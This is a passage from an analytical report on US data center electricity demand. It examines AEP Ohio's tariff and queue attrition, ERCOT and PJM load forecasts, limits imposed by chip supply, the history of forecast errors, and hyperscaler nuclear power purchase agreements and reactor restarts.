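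- **Exit.** Five years after the ramp-up, a customer can leave by paying another three years of minimum charges.

The contract runs for eight years after the ramp-up, and a customer that exits after five must pay for three more. In effect, it owes the minimum for all eight years whether or not it leaves early.

For a 1 GW campus with the slowest permitted ramp-up, the minimum charges over 12 years equal about 9.2 years of charges at full capacity. The collateral is half that, or 4.6 years' worth. A developer with a vague plan and no tenant would find it very hard to raise that much.

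The tariff also makes it harder to profit from reserved power. A customer that contracted for too much can ask AEP Ohio to pass up to 25% of its capacity to another data center, but both companies must swear that no money changed hands beyond the costs of the transfer. A speculator could presumably still sell the land or the company that holds the contract.

The amount of power shrank sharply at each step:

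| Stage | Capacity (GW) | Share of initial interest |
|---|---|---|
| Initial interest, summer 2025 | More than 30 | 100% |
| Paid for a study | 13.0 | About 43% |
| Signed a service agreement by February 2026 | 5.6 | About 19% |

The last two figures come from AEP Ohio's February letter to the commission, as described in New Project Media's *AEP Ohio touts 'right-sized load' as data center pipeline shrinks further*. The 13 GW covered 36 sites. Of the 5.6 GW with signed agreements, 4.8 GW was in central Ohio, and AEP Ohio expected all of it to be in service by 2030.

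The first drop removed about 17 GW, almost 60% of the 30 GW, even though the fee was at most $100,000 per site. Some of the developers who did not pay may have lacked the required land rights. Either way, most of the 30 GW came from plans that were not worth even a small outlay in Ohio.

The second drop is probably better evidence about duplicates. A serious developer might pay $100,000 to study each of several sites, but it would be very unlikely to sign 12-year contracts for all of them. The 5.6 GW should therefore contain few duplicates, while the 13 GW could contain many.

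AEP Ohio attributed the fall to the tariff, saying in a press release that it had worked as intended and more speculative projects had declined to sign. Critics were not convinced, according to The Marietta Times' *AEP Ohio says new data center tariff is working* (2026).

Other explanations are possible. The 30 GW had built up during a moratorium of more than two years, and some developers had probably gone elsewhere before the tariff existed. Others may have wanted to build in Ohio but disliked the connection date they were offered. AEP Ohio changed the price, lifted the moratorium and presented new service plans at about the same time, so the figures don't isolate the effect of each.

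The rest of the demand did not disappear. In the same month that AEP Ohio told regulators about the 5.6 GW, its parent company told investors that AEP Ohio had 25 GW in its queue, according to New Project Media's *AEP doubles data center pipeline to 56 GW, discusses four active RFPs*. The 25 GW may include new requests or projects that had not signed, and AEP said its queues were at different stages of development. Someone reading only the investor presentation would have seen little sign that the tariff had changed anything.

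### What has signed in Ohio since

The 5.6 GW figure was soon out of date. In March 2026, AEP (2026) announced plans for a 10 GW campus at a former uranium enrichment plant in Piketon, Ohio. The developer, SB Energy, belongs to the Japanese investment company SoftBank. Howland (2026) reported in *AEP increases investment plan 30% on generation, transmission spending* that AEP's contracted large loads across all its utilities had risen 22% to 84 GW by October, mainly because of this project, which had grown to 10.4 GW.

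One contract added almost twice as much as all the agreements AEP Ohio had reported in February. It accounted for about two-thirds of AEP's increase of roughly 15 GW.

SB Energy is an atypical customer. It has committed to pay $4.2 billion for new transmission lines, or about $420,000 per megawatt, and AEP Ohio expects power to start flowing in 2029. SB Energy also plans to build 10 GW of power plants that will connect to the local grid, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Ensure Affordable Energy* (2026).

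A payment of that size makes it very unlikely that the project is a duplicate or that the developer is just testing the market. But the transmission would cost less than 2% of the roughly $300 billion that Epoch AI's estimate implies for 10 GW of AI data centers, so SB Energy could still build less than the full 10 GW if the outlook for AI changed.

AEP Ohio's tariff removed many doubtful projects within months, but even with a price in place, one company's decision can triple a total that depends on a few enormous contracts, or make it collapse.

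### Do the Ohio results apply to Texas?

If the same 19% of the Texas queue signed contracts like Ohio's, about 89 GW would remain. If those sites drew 70% of the power they requested and developers completed 60% of them, the load would be about 37 GW. But a developer that has signed for 12 years is more likely to finish than one that has only filed a request, and a 90% completion rate would raise the load to about 56 GW. Both figures are above the model's 33 GW.

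This comparison is rough at best. Ohio's 30 GW was interest that built up during a moratorium, while developers filed most of the Texas requests within the past year or so. The Texas developers have had less time to lose interest, but they may also have filed with less care because ERCOT was about to change its rules. The 89 GW is near the top of the 65 to 90 GW that ERCOT thought might qualify for the more advanced class in Batch Zero, but ERCOT used different tests, so the match may be a coincidence.

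### How much Texas, Virginia and Pennsylvania charge

In Texas, the price has been too low or too recent to have a clear effect. The 2025 law's minimum study fee comes to $100 per megawatt for a 1 GW campus. The law also requires financial security for each megawatt, according to Mondaq's *Public Utility Commission of Texas Issues Proposed Rules for Large Load Interconnections*. A draft of the state's rules would have added a nonrefundable fee of $50,000 per megawatt to the security and other costs. The draft worried both customers and utilities, according to Mondaq's *Texas Senate Bill 6 Update*, and the commission later adopted softer rules.

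Batch Zero set a higher price by requiring most large projects to post security of $50,000 per megawatt, according to Butler Snow's *Recent Developments in Texas Data Center Interconnections*. In June, ERCOT's Jeff Billo expected about 100 GW of projects to meet the entry criteria, according to E&E News' *Texas advances major grid rules for data centers*. By July 28, about 205 GW appeared eligible.

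Vegas based the 205 GW on which projects had engineering studies and technical models, not on which had paid the security of $50,000 per megawatt, so the figure does not show that the security deterred few projects. If all those projects paid, the security would total more than $10 billion.

ERCOT received 41 requests for exceptions to the entry rules. Of these, 21 concerned the study requirement, nine concerned the deadline for the security, and only one asked to skip the security altogether. These counts suggest that money was not the main obstacle, but only weakly, since developers who had decided not to pay would probably not have requested an exception.

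A better test will come after the study, when developers will have to post security for their projects and prove that they control suitable sites. ERCOT's *New Batch Connection Process for Large Electricity Users* (2026) set the deadline for these commitments at around June 2027, but the governor's audit has since delayed the process.

AEP Texas had 36 GW of large loads with letters of agreement that complied with Senate Bill 6 in early 2026, up from 13 GW the previous fall, Utility Dive reported. AEP Ohio's pipeline shrank over roughly the same months, perhaps partly because its contracts require much more collateral. For a large campus with the slowest ramp-up, each dollar of AEP Ohio's monthly charge per kilowatt adds about $55,000 per megawatt to the collateral. Large customers typically pay several dollars per kilowatt, so a developer without an exemption would have to put up several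 times the Texas amount.

Some of the growth in Texas could have come from Ohio, because a developer with a request in each state would drop the one that costs more. Neither utility's totals can show how often this happened.

In November 2025, Virginia's State Corporation Commission approved a new rate class for Dominion's largest customers, starting in January 2027. These customers will sign 14-year contracts and pay for at least 85% of their contracted transmission and distribution capacity and 60% of their contracted generation capacity. Because these minimums apply to customers with a service agreement, they should most affect the most firmly committed part of Dominion's pipeline. Developers at the study stage can still leave without paying them, so the pipeline's reported total could remain high.

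The Pennsylvania utility PPL told Levy that developers have backed the data centers in its forecast with contracts, often with tens of millions of dollars at stake, and its chief executive insisted that the projects "are real." That is too much for a speculator with no backers, but even $50 million is only a third of one percent of the cost of a 500 MW campus, which is about $15 billion.

### Who drops out when requests cost money

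Small fees do little to deter speculation, but a large deposit raises the chance of success a speculator needs to break even. Suppose a speculator would make a hypothetical profit of $100,000 per megawatt by selling a site with a grid connection. If a failed attempt costs only a study fee of $100 per megawatt, the speculator breaks even with a one-in-a-thousand chance of finding a buyer. If the speculator would lose a deposit of $50,000 per megawatt, it needs a one-in-three chance.

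A deposit also deters speculators less if they can get it back. A speculator who can withdraw and recover a $50,000 deposit loses only the cost of borrowing the money. ERCOT accepts letters of credit as evidence of security, so a developer with a willing bank may not have to put up any cash.

The main objection to high prices is that they may remove the wrong projects. The Buckeye Institute, a free-market think tank in Ohio, argues that the AEP Ohio tariff treats the utility's most promising customers as liabilities and makes the state less competitive. It wants the Ohio Supreme Court to overturn the tariff. Borenstein also notes that companies with large balance sheets can bear the risk of long contracts more easily than small developers. Google was the first to accept the Ohio terms.

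AEP Ohio's collateral rule widens this gap because it exempts companies with strong credit and plenty of cash. A small developer with a real project may have to post hundreds of millions of dollars in collateral, while a hyperscaler that is less sure of its plans may post none. The tariff does let a richer sponsor sign the contract alongside the developer and meet the financial test on its behalf, so a small developer could still qualify for the exemption if a wealthy tenant agreed to share the obligation.

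Large technology companies support some financial requirements for grid connection. According to St. John, Google, Meta, Microsoft and others proposed their own version of the Ohio tariff in 2024, which also had minimum payments but looser terms elsewhere. Their trade group, the Data Center Coalition, has asked regulators to check whether projects are commercially ready. These companies could benefit from such rules because they compete with speculators for grid capacity.

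Losing small developers does not necessarily reduce AI demand much. The companies that train the largest models are rich or have rich backers, and if a small developer drops out, its tenant can often rent space elsewhere, which moves the demand to another utility's queue. The drop in requests after one state sets a price therefore overstates how much of the country's demand is false. If every project had requests in three states and only Ohio charged for them, Ohio could lose nearly all its requests while the number of data centers in the country stayed the same.

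Rich companies that request more power than they need are a harder problem. A hyperscaler could pay for two sites as insurance against delays and use only one. Minimum charges make this expensive, but a company that fears falling behind its competitors may think it worth the money. Such a company would pass all of utilities' financial tests, and outsiders could not tell its spare site from the one it meant to use.

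## How requests become utility load forecasts, and how accurate the forecasts are

Before planning new power plants, a utility makes a load forecast, an estimate of how much power its customers will draw in each future year. Regulators rely on these forecasts when they approve plants and lines, and grid operators use them to check whether supply will keep up. Of the large loads that request power, the utility tries to include only those it expects to serve. A forecast should therefore be a better guide to AI demand than a queue, but only if the forecaster has removed most of the doubtful projects.

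### From a request to a forecast

Forecasters start with existing customers and project their demand from trends in population, the economy and the weather. They then add the new large loads, which those trends would miss. For a single project, a simple version of the calculation is:

**Load in a given year = C × p × g × u**

- C is the capacity the developer requested.
- p is the probability that the project will be built.
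- g is the share of the site that will be running by that year, which depends on the ramp-up.
- u is the share of its capacity that a full site draws at its peak.

Suppose a developer requests 500 MW. If the forecaster gives the project a 60% chance of being built, expects half of it to be running by 2030 and assumes that a full site draws 70% of its capacity, the project adds 105 MW to the 2030 forecast. Counting the whole request would add almost five times as much. The forecaster converts peak demand to annual energy by multiplying it by the load factor and the hours in a year. At a load factor of 80%, 105 MW of peak demand equals about 736 gigawatt-hours a year.

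Utilities differ most in how they set p. The consultancy E3 described four approaches in Bessasparis, Ramirez and colleagues (2025), *Forecasting Large Loads in the Age of AI and Data Centers*:

- AEP Ohio counts only projects with signed letters of agreement and electric service agreements.
- Arizona Public Service forecasts each very large customer separately, using its contracts and its place in the queue, and then applies a discount.
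- Georgia Power simulates thousands of possible futures. In each one, a computer randomly decides whether a project chooses the utility's territory, when it starts and how large it is. The utility uses the median result.
- Dominion models high-growth and low-growth cases and blends them into a moderate one.

AEP Ohio's approach excludes most speculative projects, but it misses real ones that have not yet signed agreements, so it forecasts the next few years better than the next ten. Georgia Power's simulation covers more projects, but its probabilities are still judgments, and a slump in AI investment could make many projects fail at once. Georgia Power's expected large loads fell by 6 GW between the second and third quarters of 2025 as projects left its pipeline.

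Forecasters can measure u and the load factor at existing sites, and the results are often lower than planners assume. Bessasparis and colleagues report that PG&E, a California utility, found its data centers peaked at about 67% of their nameplate load on average. In one large utility's territory, E3 found that fewer than half of the data centers had load factors above 80%, and only two were above 90%, the range many planners assume.

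### PJM's large-load adjustments

PJM forecasts ordinary demand itself and relies on utilities for information about data centers. Each utility reports the new large loads it expects, and PJM's forecasters review the evidence and decide how much to add to the forecast. PJM calls these additions large-load adjustments.

In its 2025 forecast, PJM expected peak demand to rise by 32 GW between 2024 and 2030, with data centers accounting for about 30 GW of the increase. In its 2026 forecast, PJM expects the largest increase through 2030 in Dominion's zone, according to Certrec's *Commercial Electricity Sales Have Soared in Virginia, Driven by Data Centers*.

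In its earlier submission for Ohio, for example, AEP counted 60% of the capacity requested by customers that were ready to sign, so a 500 MW request from such a customer would have added 300 MW to the forecast.

The 60% was a billing minimum, not a measurement of use. If AEP used the 85% minimum from its newer tariff instead, the same campus would add 425 MW to the forecast, even though its computers would draw no more power.

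AEP has since halved its forecast, but in February 2026 manufacturers were still accusing it of inflating data center demand, according to the title of a Utility Dive story cited in *Predicting the Unpredictable* by Rosenberg, Goldberg and colleagues.

PJM's regional total combines forecasts from utilities that use very different methods. For example, Dominion's 30.1 GW of engineering letters would add nothing to a forecast that counted only service agreements, but 9 GW to one that gave each letter a 30% chance of going ahead. PJM could also count a project twice if it has requests in both Ohio and Virginia.

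### ERCOT's forecast and its first correction

ERCOT used to count only projects with signed contracts. After a 2023 state law, it changed its rules so that utilities could also count projects without a signed contract if a utility officer signed a letter attesting to the expected demand.

Vegas, Rickerson and Scheel (2025), in *Long-Term Load Forecast Update (2025-2031) and Methodology Changes*, reported that the utilities' forecast of data center growth by 2030 had risen from 29.6 GW to 78 GW in a year. The number of projects backed by officers' letters had risen from 92 to 281. Some of this growth may have come from better reporting, since 17 utilities responded to ERCOT's survey in 2025, up from seven in 2024.

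ERCOT then checked what had happened to earlier projects:

- New large loads with start dates from 2022 to 2024 had started about 220 days late on average.
- Data centers from the same years had drawn 49.8% of the power they requested.
- Of the load that officers' letters had promised for 2024, 55.4% was in service by February 2025.

ERCOT used these results to make an adjusted forecast, in which it delayed every new large load by 180 days, counted data centers at 49.8% of their requests, and reduced all loads backed by letters to 55.4%. A 100 MW data center with a contract therefore counted as 49.8 MW. One with only a letter counted as 27.6 MW because both reductions applied.

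These percentages combine projects that failed, projects that were late and projects that had not yet reached full demand. A data center that opened in late 2024 had little time to reach full demand before ERCOT measured it, so the discount could be too large for the long run. It could also be too small, because ERCOT applied it to projects due as late as 2031, which have much more time to fail.

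For transmission planning, the state's utility commission approved a less cautious version. According to ERCOT's *2025 RTP Assumptions* (2025), this version counted contracted loads in full and dropped the 180-day delay, but kept the discounts for projects with letters. The resulting demand forecast for 2031 was about 159 GW, compared with 218 GW in the utilities' original figures.

### The 2026 forecast that ERCOT rejected

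The next year's numbers were far higher. On April 15, 2026, ERCOT filed a preliminary forecast in which demand reached 368 GW by 2032. Vegas (2026), in *CEO Update*, separated ERCOT's own base forecast from the large and medium loads that utilities had reported:

| Year | Base forecast (GW) | With loads reported by utilities (GW) | New large data centers, excluding crypto (GW) |
|---|---|---|---|
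| 2026 | 98 | 112 | 7 |
| 2027 | 101 | 153 | 40 |
| 2028 | 102 | 221 | 99 |
| 2029 | 105 | 278 | 149 |
| 2030 | 107 | 320 | 187 |
| 2032 | 111 | 368 | 228 |

The last column is included in the one before it. The base forecast, which covers economic growth, electric vehicles and large loads already running, grows by only 13 GW in six years, so nearly all the rest of the increase comes from projects that utilities reported. The utilities' figures also raised the total forecast for 2031 from 218 GW to 347 GW in a single year, an increase larger than Texas's record peak demand.

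On the day ERCOT filed the forecast, Vegas said in its announcement, "We believe this forecast to be higher than expected future load growth" (ERCOT, 2026). ERCOT's general counsel told the state utility commission that ERCOT had concerns about using the numbers for any study of the grid, according to Utility Dive. ERCOT filed the forecast despite these doubts because Senate Bill 6 required it to include the utilities' data.

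The preliminary forecast of 112 GW for 2026 was already too high. ERCOT separately expected a summer peak of 90.5 to 98 GW, and demand reached 91.1 GW on July 22. The summer's final peak may have been higher, because average demand stayed at record levels through late August.

In May, ERCOT's *Proposal to Adjust 2026 Long-Term Load Forecast* (2026) offered the commission two ways to correct the forecast. One would have taken the computing projects that utilities had expected to be energized by March 1, 2026, and used the share that succeeded to discount future projects. The other would count only projects that qualified for Batch Zero.

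ERCOT preferred Batch Zero because it would lead to an actual transmission plan and because the industry had scrutinized its entry rules more. On June 18, the commission agreed and told ERCOT to use the base-load class, which contains the most advanced projects. According to ERCOT, commissioners said this would base planning on actual numbers.

The corrected forecast was due in mid-August, but the governor's audit delayed the project classifications it depends on. ERCOT recommended waiting for the final classifications, which were still unfinished at the start of December.

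In July, between 65 and 90 GW of projects appeared eligible as base load. Adding them to the 111 GW base forecast for 2032 gives a rough estimate of about 176 to 201 GW, or around half of the preliminary total. The true sum would be slightly lower because some of these projects are already running and are counted in both figures. If the new sites peaked at half of their approved capacity, the total would be about 144 to 156 GW.

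The correction could also leave out real demand. Less advanced projects that might qualify for Batch Zero total at least 114 GW, and ERCOT will probably find capacity for some of them by 2032. The base-load figure is a good test of which projects are ready now but gives little information about those that will start later.

### What a site-by-site forecast found in Texas

ERCOT also worked with the consultancy DNV on a forecast that relied much less on the queue. Rosenberg and colleagues started mainly with publicly announced data centers, then checked a sample against permits, satellite images, press reports and developer interviews. For later years, they took national growth from outside forecasts and estimated how much of it would go to Texas.

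They also had meter readings from 54 data centers. After about two years of operation, the average site had peaked at 40% to 50% of its approved grid connection. Its typical daily peak was about 20% of the connection for the first 1,000 days and about 30% after five and a half years.

These readings are the best evidence in Texas of how data centers' power use grows over time, but they provide little evidence about AI sites. Only six of the 54 sites were hyperscale AI facilities, and the long-run averages came from sites with at least four and a half years of data, which began operating before the current AI boom. AI sites may use a larger share of their connection capacity. E3's paper is also inconsistent about AI training, describing it as having minimal variability in one place and as more cyclical than other computing in another.

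DNV and ERCOT expected Texas data centers to draw 14.1 GW at the system's peak in 2035, up from 2.8 GW in 2025. Their high-growth estimate was 17.4 GW. The utilities' figure for new data centers in 2032 was 228 GW, about 16 times DNV and ERCOT's main estimate for 2035.

Part of the gap comes from comparing requested capacity with actual draw. Rosenberg and colleagues expected 48 GW of installed data center capacity in 2035, still only about a fifth of the utilities' figure. The rest of the gap comes mostly from disagreement about which projects are real. Many entries in the request log gave the forecasters no way to identify the project, and they largely left these out.

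The DNV forecast may be too low. Its project data ended in July 2025, just as the Texas queue began its fastest growth, and its model of where data centers are built used only one year of changes. Even if a tenth of the 65 GW that appeared eligible as base load in July 2026 was for other industries, the remaining 58 GW would exceed DNV's estimate for 2035. The developers of these projects have not finished building, but many have made commitments that would be expensive to abandon.

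### National forecasts against the market

The consultancy Grid Strategies adds up the forecasts that utilities and grid operators submit to FERC. Forecast five-year growth in the country's summer peak rose from 24 GW in 2022 to 38 GW in 2023, 64 GW in 2024 and 166 GW in 2025, according to the firm's latest load growth report, *National Load Growth Report 2025* (November 2025). Data centers accounted for about 90 GW of the 2025 figure.

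Energy Central's *Some load forecasts using 'unrealistically high load factors'* reported that market analysts expected only about 65 GW of new data center load by 2030. If the analysts are right, the utilities' data center figure is almost 40% too high. Duplicate requests are the likely reason for the difference. Even with the analysts' figure, total load growth would be about 140 GW, though Grid Strategies vice president John Wilson thought supply problems could delay some of it until the early 2030s.

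Grid Strategies also found that utilities expected new load to run at a load factor of 96%. Wilson called this unrealistic because even AI data centers need to stop for maintenance. The assumption affects forecasts of energy use more than forecasts of peak demand. A 90 GW load uses about 757 terawatt-hours a year at a 96% load factor and 631 at 80%, so utilities that planned for the higher figure could buy far too much fuel or generation.

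In the scenarios in EPRI's *Powering Intelligence 2026* (2026), data centers use 9% to 17% of US electricity by 2030, up from 4% to 5% today. EPRI built the scenarios from data centers in operation, under construction and announced.

These scenarios can be roughly compared with the utilities' forecasts by converting them to average power. If the country used 5,000 terawatt-hours in 2030, data centers would average 51 to 97 GW across EPRI's range, about 30 to 76 GW more than the 20 to 22 GW they averaged in 2024. The utilities' 90 GW at a 96% load factor would average 86 GW, above the top of that growth range. The analysts' 65 GW at an 80% load factor would average 52 GW, near the middle of it.

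### The chip-supply ceiling

The number of AI chips in the world limits how much power AI data centers can use, however many requests developers file. The limit is the number of chips multiplied by the power each one uses, including its share of the server, then converted to facility power. For example, 10 million chips at 1.5 kW each would need 15 GW of IT power, or about 20 GW of facility power.

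In ERCOT's preliminary forecast, new data centers in Texas grow by 32 GW in 2027 alone. That is more than the total power capacity of AI data centers worldwide at the end of 2025, which Epoch AI estimates at about 30 GW. Some of the Texas data centers would do work other than AI, but meeting the forecast would still require an extraordinary increase in chip production and leave very few chips for customers elsewhere.

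The ceiling also makes the forecast for 2032 very hard to believe. If Texas had 228 GW of AI data centers and a fifth of the world's AI capacity, the world would have 1,140 GW of them. That is more than the peak demand of the United States, about 830 GW based on the growth figures in Wilson and Meyer (2025), *Forecasting for Large Loads*.

The national forecasts are easier to reconcile with chip supply. If the utilities' 90 GW of new data centers were all for AI and half of the world's new AI capacity went to the United States, worldwide AI capacity would have to grow from 30 GW to 210 GW in five years, or nearly 50% a year. With the analysts' 65 GW, it would have to grow about 40% a year. Both rates are fast but could be possible, since US data center capacity of all kinds grew by 42% between August 2024 and July 2025, according to Rosenberg and colleagues.

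Capacity grew by 13.1 GW that year. Five more years at the same pace would add about 65 GW of capacity but less load, because sites rarely use all their capacity. Companies would probably have to build faster than that to reach even the analysts' forecast.

Chip supply is most useful for checking forecasts a year or two ahead, because over longer periods chipmakers can build factories and newer chips may use more power each. Some new chips will also replace old ones instead of adding to demand. A worldwide limit on chip supply cannot show which utility's forecast is wrong, because a single region could get an unusually large share.

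### The record of past forecasts

Utilities have overestimated growth in electricity demand before. For two decades before the 1970s, demand rose along with the economy, and utilities planned for this to continue. Then energy prices quadrupled, customers conserved and growth slowed sharply. The Washington Public Power Supply System had started five nuclear plants and finished only one. Its default became the second-largest municipal bond failure in US history, according to Bessasparis and colleagues.

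Forecasters have also overestimated computing's demand for electricity. In 1999, Peter Huber and Mark Mills wrote in *Forbes* that the digital economy could need half of US electricity within a decade. Data centers used 4.4% in 2023, according to a Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimate cited in The Deep Dive's *US Data Centers Now Consume 7% of Total National Power Demand*. That figure excludes computers in homes and offices, but they use far too little electricity to bring the total close to half.

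In 2018, Lawrence Berkeley researchers compared load forecasts that 12 western utilities had made in the mid-2000s with actual load. Most of the utilities had overestimated growth. The period included the 2008 recession, which few utilities could have predicted, but a sudden change in the economy could also make forecasts of AI demand wrong.

These cases are a reason for caution, but they don't closely match the current forecasts. Utilities in the 1970s extended a trend across millions of customers, whereas today's forecasters can name many of the companies behind the growth and ask them for money. Individual projects should therefore be easier to check, but the total depends on a few companies' plans.

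### Why forecasts can also be too low

After about two decades of flat demand, many utilities had little experience with growth. Their 2022 forecasts, at 24 GW, look far too low compared with later forecasts, even if the later ones are inflated. EPRI's latest range for 2030 is 60% higher than its previous one.

Actual use has also risen quickly. The Deep Dive reported that data centers already accounted for roughly 7% of US electricity demand, more than the 6% or so that the International Energy Agency had expected by 2026. They caused about half of the growth in US electricity demand in 2025. In Texas, installed data center capacity grew from 5.8 GW to 9 GW in about a year, an increase of 55%.

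Experts disagree on current demand, however, so they cannot measure growth very precisely. The International Energy Agency's 7% is well above EPRI's 4% to 5%. For 2026, S&P Global (2026) put data center demand at 4 GW in the ERCOT region, while another S&P Global (2026) outlook put it at 13.5 GW for all of Texas. The parts of Texas outside ERCOT are too small to explain a threefold difference. The two figures probably measure different things, such as average use and total capacity.

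The record electricity demand in Texas in the summer of 2026 is also weaker evidence than it seems. Ascend Analytics' *ERCOT Load Continues to Reach Record Highs* (2026) reports that the US Energy Information Administration cited sustained heat as a cause.

If a forecast is too low, utilities may have to buy emergency power, postpone maintenance and run costly backup plants, and new factories may go elsewhere. Because large transmission projects take 5 to 10 years, a utility that waits until every data center has signed a contract may be unable to serve them on time.

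### Who gains from a high forecast

Regulated utilities earn a return on the money they invest in plants and lines, so a forecast that justifies more construction can raise their profits. In PJM, a higher forecast means the grid operator buys more generating capacity at auction, which tends to raise the price and benefit owners of existing power plants. A large pipeline also appeals to investors.

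Other customers bear much of the risk that expected data centers are not built. For example, a utility that has $1 billion in annual fixed costs and expects to sell 10 terawatt-hours needs 10 cents per kilowatt-hour to cover them. If the data centers do not come and it sells only 8, it needs 12.5 cents. Georgia Power has warned regulators that rates could rise if it buys new generation and the expected customers do not appear. Minimum charges like AEP Ohio's shift some of this risk back to data centers.

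Grid operators earn no return on new lines, but they also have a reason to prefer high forecasts, because the public will blame them more readily for blackouts than for excess capacity. A high forecast can also make supply look short when it isn't. In February 2025, ERCOT used the utilities' figures to project that supply would fall 6.2% short of demand in the tightest hour of summer 2026. By June 2026, it put the risk of an energy emergency in July's riskiest hour at less than 1%. New power plants and batteries helped, adding 10.8 GW since the previous summer, according to Vegas's June 2026 *CEO Update*.

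ERCOT was more cautious in its budget forecast than in its forecast for grid planning. It charges a fee on the electricity customers use, so it would run short of money if it overestimated demand. For the budget forecast, it delayed new large loads by a full year instead of 180 days and counted only 20% of the energy use expected from projects backed by officers' letters. In its adjusted forecast for grid planning, it counted 55.4% of the demand from the same projects.

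## Long-term power purchases and nuclear restarts

A load forecast seldom shows which company will use the power. But when a technology company buys electricity directly from a power plant, it usually announces the deal, including the plant's name, the capacity and the contract length. These deals are normally power purchase agreements (PPAs), in which the buyer agrees to pay for some or all of a plant's output for many years.

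Hyperscalers, the companies that run very large cloud data centers, have bought wind and solar power through long-term contracts for more than a decade. Since 2024, Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft have announced US nuclear deals that add up to about 21 GW, counting every option and long-range target. About 8 GW of that is existing output from running reactors, and more than 9 GW would come from reactors not yet built.

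### What the buyer commits to

Nuclear PPAs usually last 15 to 25 years, which gives the seller the steady income it needs to justify spending on an old plant or to borrow for a new one. In *Why we're backing America's existing nuclear plants*, Google's account of its nuclear deals, Corio (2026) writes that Google's role as anchor customer gives Constellation, the largest US nuclear operator, the certainty it needs to invest.

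The buyer contracts for either a fixed number of megawatts or a share of the plant's output. Meta's contract for the Clinton plant in Illinois covers 1,121 MW. Constellation's reactors ran at 93% of their full output in the second quarter of 2026, according to Nuclear News' *Second-quarter updates from Constellation* (2026). At that rate, Clinton would produce about 9.1 terawatt-hours a year, or 1,040 MW on average.

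A megawatt in a PPA is different from a megawatt in an interconnection queue, where developers request enough power for a site's peak. US data centers use, on average, around half of their nominal IT capacity, so the Clinton nuclear plant could match the annual electricity use of data centers with about 2 GW of nominal capacity.

Companies rarely publish the price in a power purchase agreement (PPA), which is typically a fixed amount per megawatt-hour or one that rises on a schedule. They more often publish the start date, which can be years away. Constellation signed nuclear PPAs for roughly 920 MW in the second quarter of 2026, and deliveries will begin between 2029 and 2032.

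Exit terms are usually confidential too. In a typical PPA, the buyer can leave without paying if the seller misses a final deadline for starting deliveries. A buyer that leaves for its own reasons owes the seller's loss, which is roughly the contract price minus the market price, multiplied by the remaining output.

If a buyer has ten years left on a contract for 8 million megawatt-hours a year at $80 each, and the market price is $60, leaving would cost about $1.6 billion before discounting. If the market price were $90, the buyer might owe nothing, because the seller could earn more from someone else. Leaving a PPA is therefore expensive mainly when the market price is below the contract price. AEP Ohio's data center tariff binds a customer more tightly, because the customer owes minimum charges for one particular site regardless of the market price.

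### How a company can buy power without using it

In a physical PPA, the buyer takes ownership of the electricity where the plant feeds it into the grid. The buyer can then resell the electricity or have a supplier deliver power to its sites. In a financial PPA, also called a virtual PPA, the plant sells its electricity on the market. One party then pays the other the difference between the market price and the agreed price.

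For example, a company signs a financial PPA for 1,000 MW at $80 per megawatt-hour, and the plant runs at full output for an hour:

| Market price per MWh | Plant's market revenue | Settlement | Plant's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 | $50,000 | Company pays $30,000 | $80,000 |
| $80 | $80,000 | None | $80,000 |
| $110 | $110,000 | Plant pays $30,000 | $80,000 |

The company has bought an hour's output from a large reactor, and it doesn't need to own any computers. Under a physical contract, it can likewise pay the plant $80,000 for the electricity, resell it for $50,000, and lose the same $30,000.

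The contract becomes a hedge if the company also runs a data center that buys 1,000 MW of power at the market price. When power costs $50, the company pays $50,000 for an hour's electricity and $30,000 to the plant. When power costs $110, it pays $110,000 and gets $30,000 back. Either way, it spends $80,000 for the hour. The hedge is imperfect if the data center is far from the plant, because prices vary by location. If power cost $60 at the data center and $50 at the plant, the company would spend $90,000 for the hour.

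Amazon recently agreed to buy power from Calvert Cliffs, a nuclear plant in Maryland. All the plant's electricity will still go to the regional grid, and Amazon signed a separate retail contract to supply its operations there, according to InternetUA's *Amazon уклала 20-річну угоду на постачання 690 МВт електроенергії у США* (2026), which relays a report by OilPrice. Neither contract gives a new data center a grid connection, which Amazon would still have to request from a utility.

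Adding power purchase agreements (PPAs) to queue totals counts some demand twice, because a data center may appear in a queue as a request for power and again in its owner's PPA. The overlap isn't marked in either record.

### Other reasons to buy nuclear power

Reactors produce almost no carbon emissions and run day and night, so they help companies meet clean-energy targets. When it announced the Clinton contract, Constellation (2025) said the power would support Meta's clean energy goals and its operations in the region. Microsoft described its purchase from Three Mile Island as a way to match the power its data centers use in the PJM region with carbon-free energy. Both companies already had many data centers that ran partly on fossil fuels, so they could have wanted these contracts even if they weren't planning new data centers.

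Companies with large existing data centers also sign long contracts to protect themselves from rising electricity prices. This motive applies to ordinary cloud computing as much as to AI.

Hyperscalers also want to show that they are not raising other people's bills. Corio promises new capacity "at no cost to other ratepayers" and emphasizes construction jobs. Oracle, which is developing a large data center in Wisconsin, announced in October 2026 that it would subscribe to part of the output of the state's Point Beach nuclear plant. Oracle says it will absorb about $300 million in rising energy costs, according to World Nuclear News' *Google and Oracle deals support long-term US plant operations* (2026). State regulators must still approve the subscription. A company that needs permits and public support for a data center may find such a deal worthwhile even if it could buy cheaper power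 elsewhere.

Companies with little connection to AI have similar motives. Walmart agreed in June 2026 to buy 176 MW from Constellation's Dresden plant in Illinois, mainly for a distribution center. Constellation did not name the customers for the rest of its 920 MW, so outsiders cannot tell how much of that power is for data centers.

### The three restarts

Three closed US nuclear plants are preparing to run again. Together they would supply about 2.25 GW, according to Tom's Hardware's *US restarts three shut-down nuclear reactors to feed AI data centers*. Only two of the restarts began with a hyperscaler as the buyer, although the title links all three to AI data centers.

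| Plant | Capacity | Buyer | Planned restart | Latest status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crane, Pennsylvania | 835 MW | Microsoft, 20 years | Second half of 2027 | Environmental review complete, license requests submitted (September 2026) |
| Duane Arnold, Iowa | About 615 MW | Google, 25 years, most of the output | Early 2029 | Federal loan closed, restart approval pending (September 2026) |
| Palisades, Michigan | 805 MW | Two electric cooperatives | No date from the owner | Fuel loaded, tests under way (November 2026) |

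Crane is the new name of Three Mile Island Unit 1, which closed in 2019. (The 1979 accident happened at Unit 2.) Constellation announced the restart and Microsoft's contract in September 2024 and originally planned to restart the reactor in 2028. It now says the work is ahead of schedule, according to World Nuclear News' *NRC completes environmental review of Crane restart* (2026). The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses US reactors, finished its environmental review in September. Constellation had also asked the NRC for an exemption and three license amendments.

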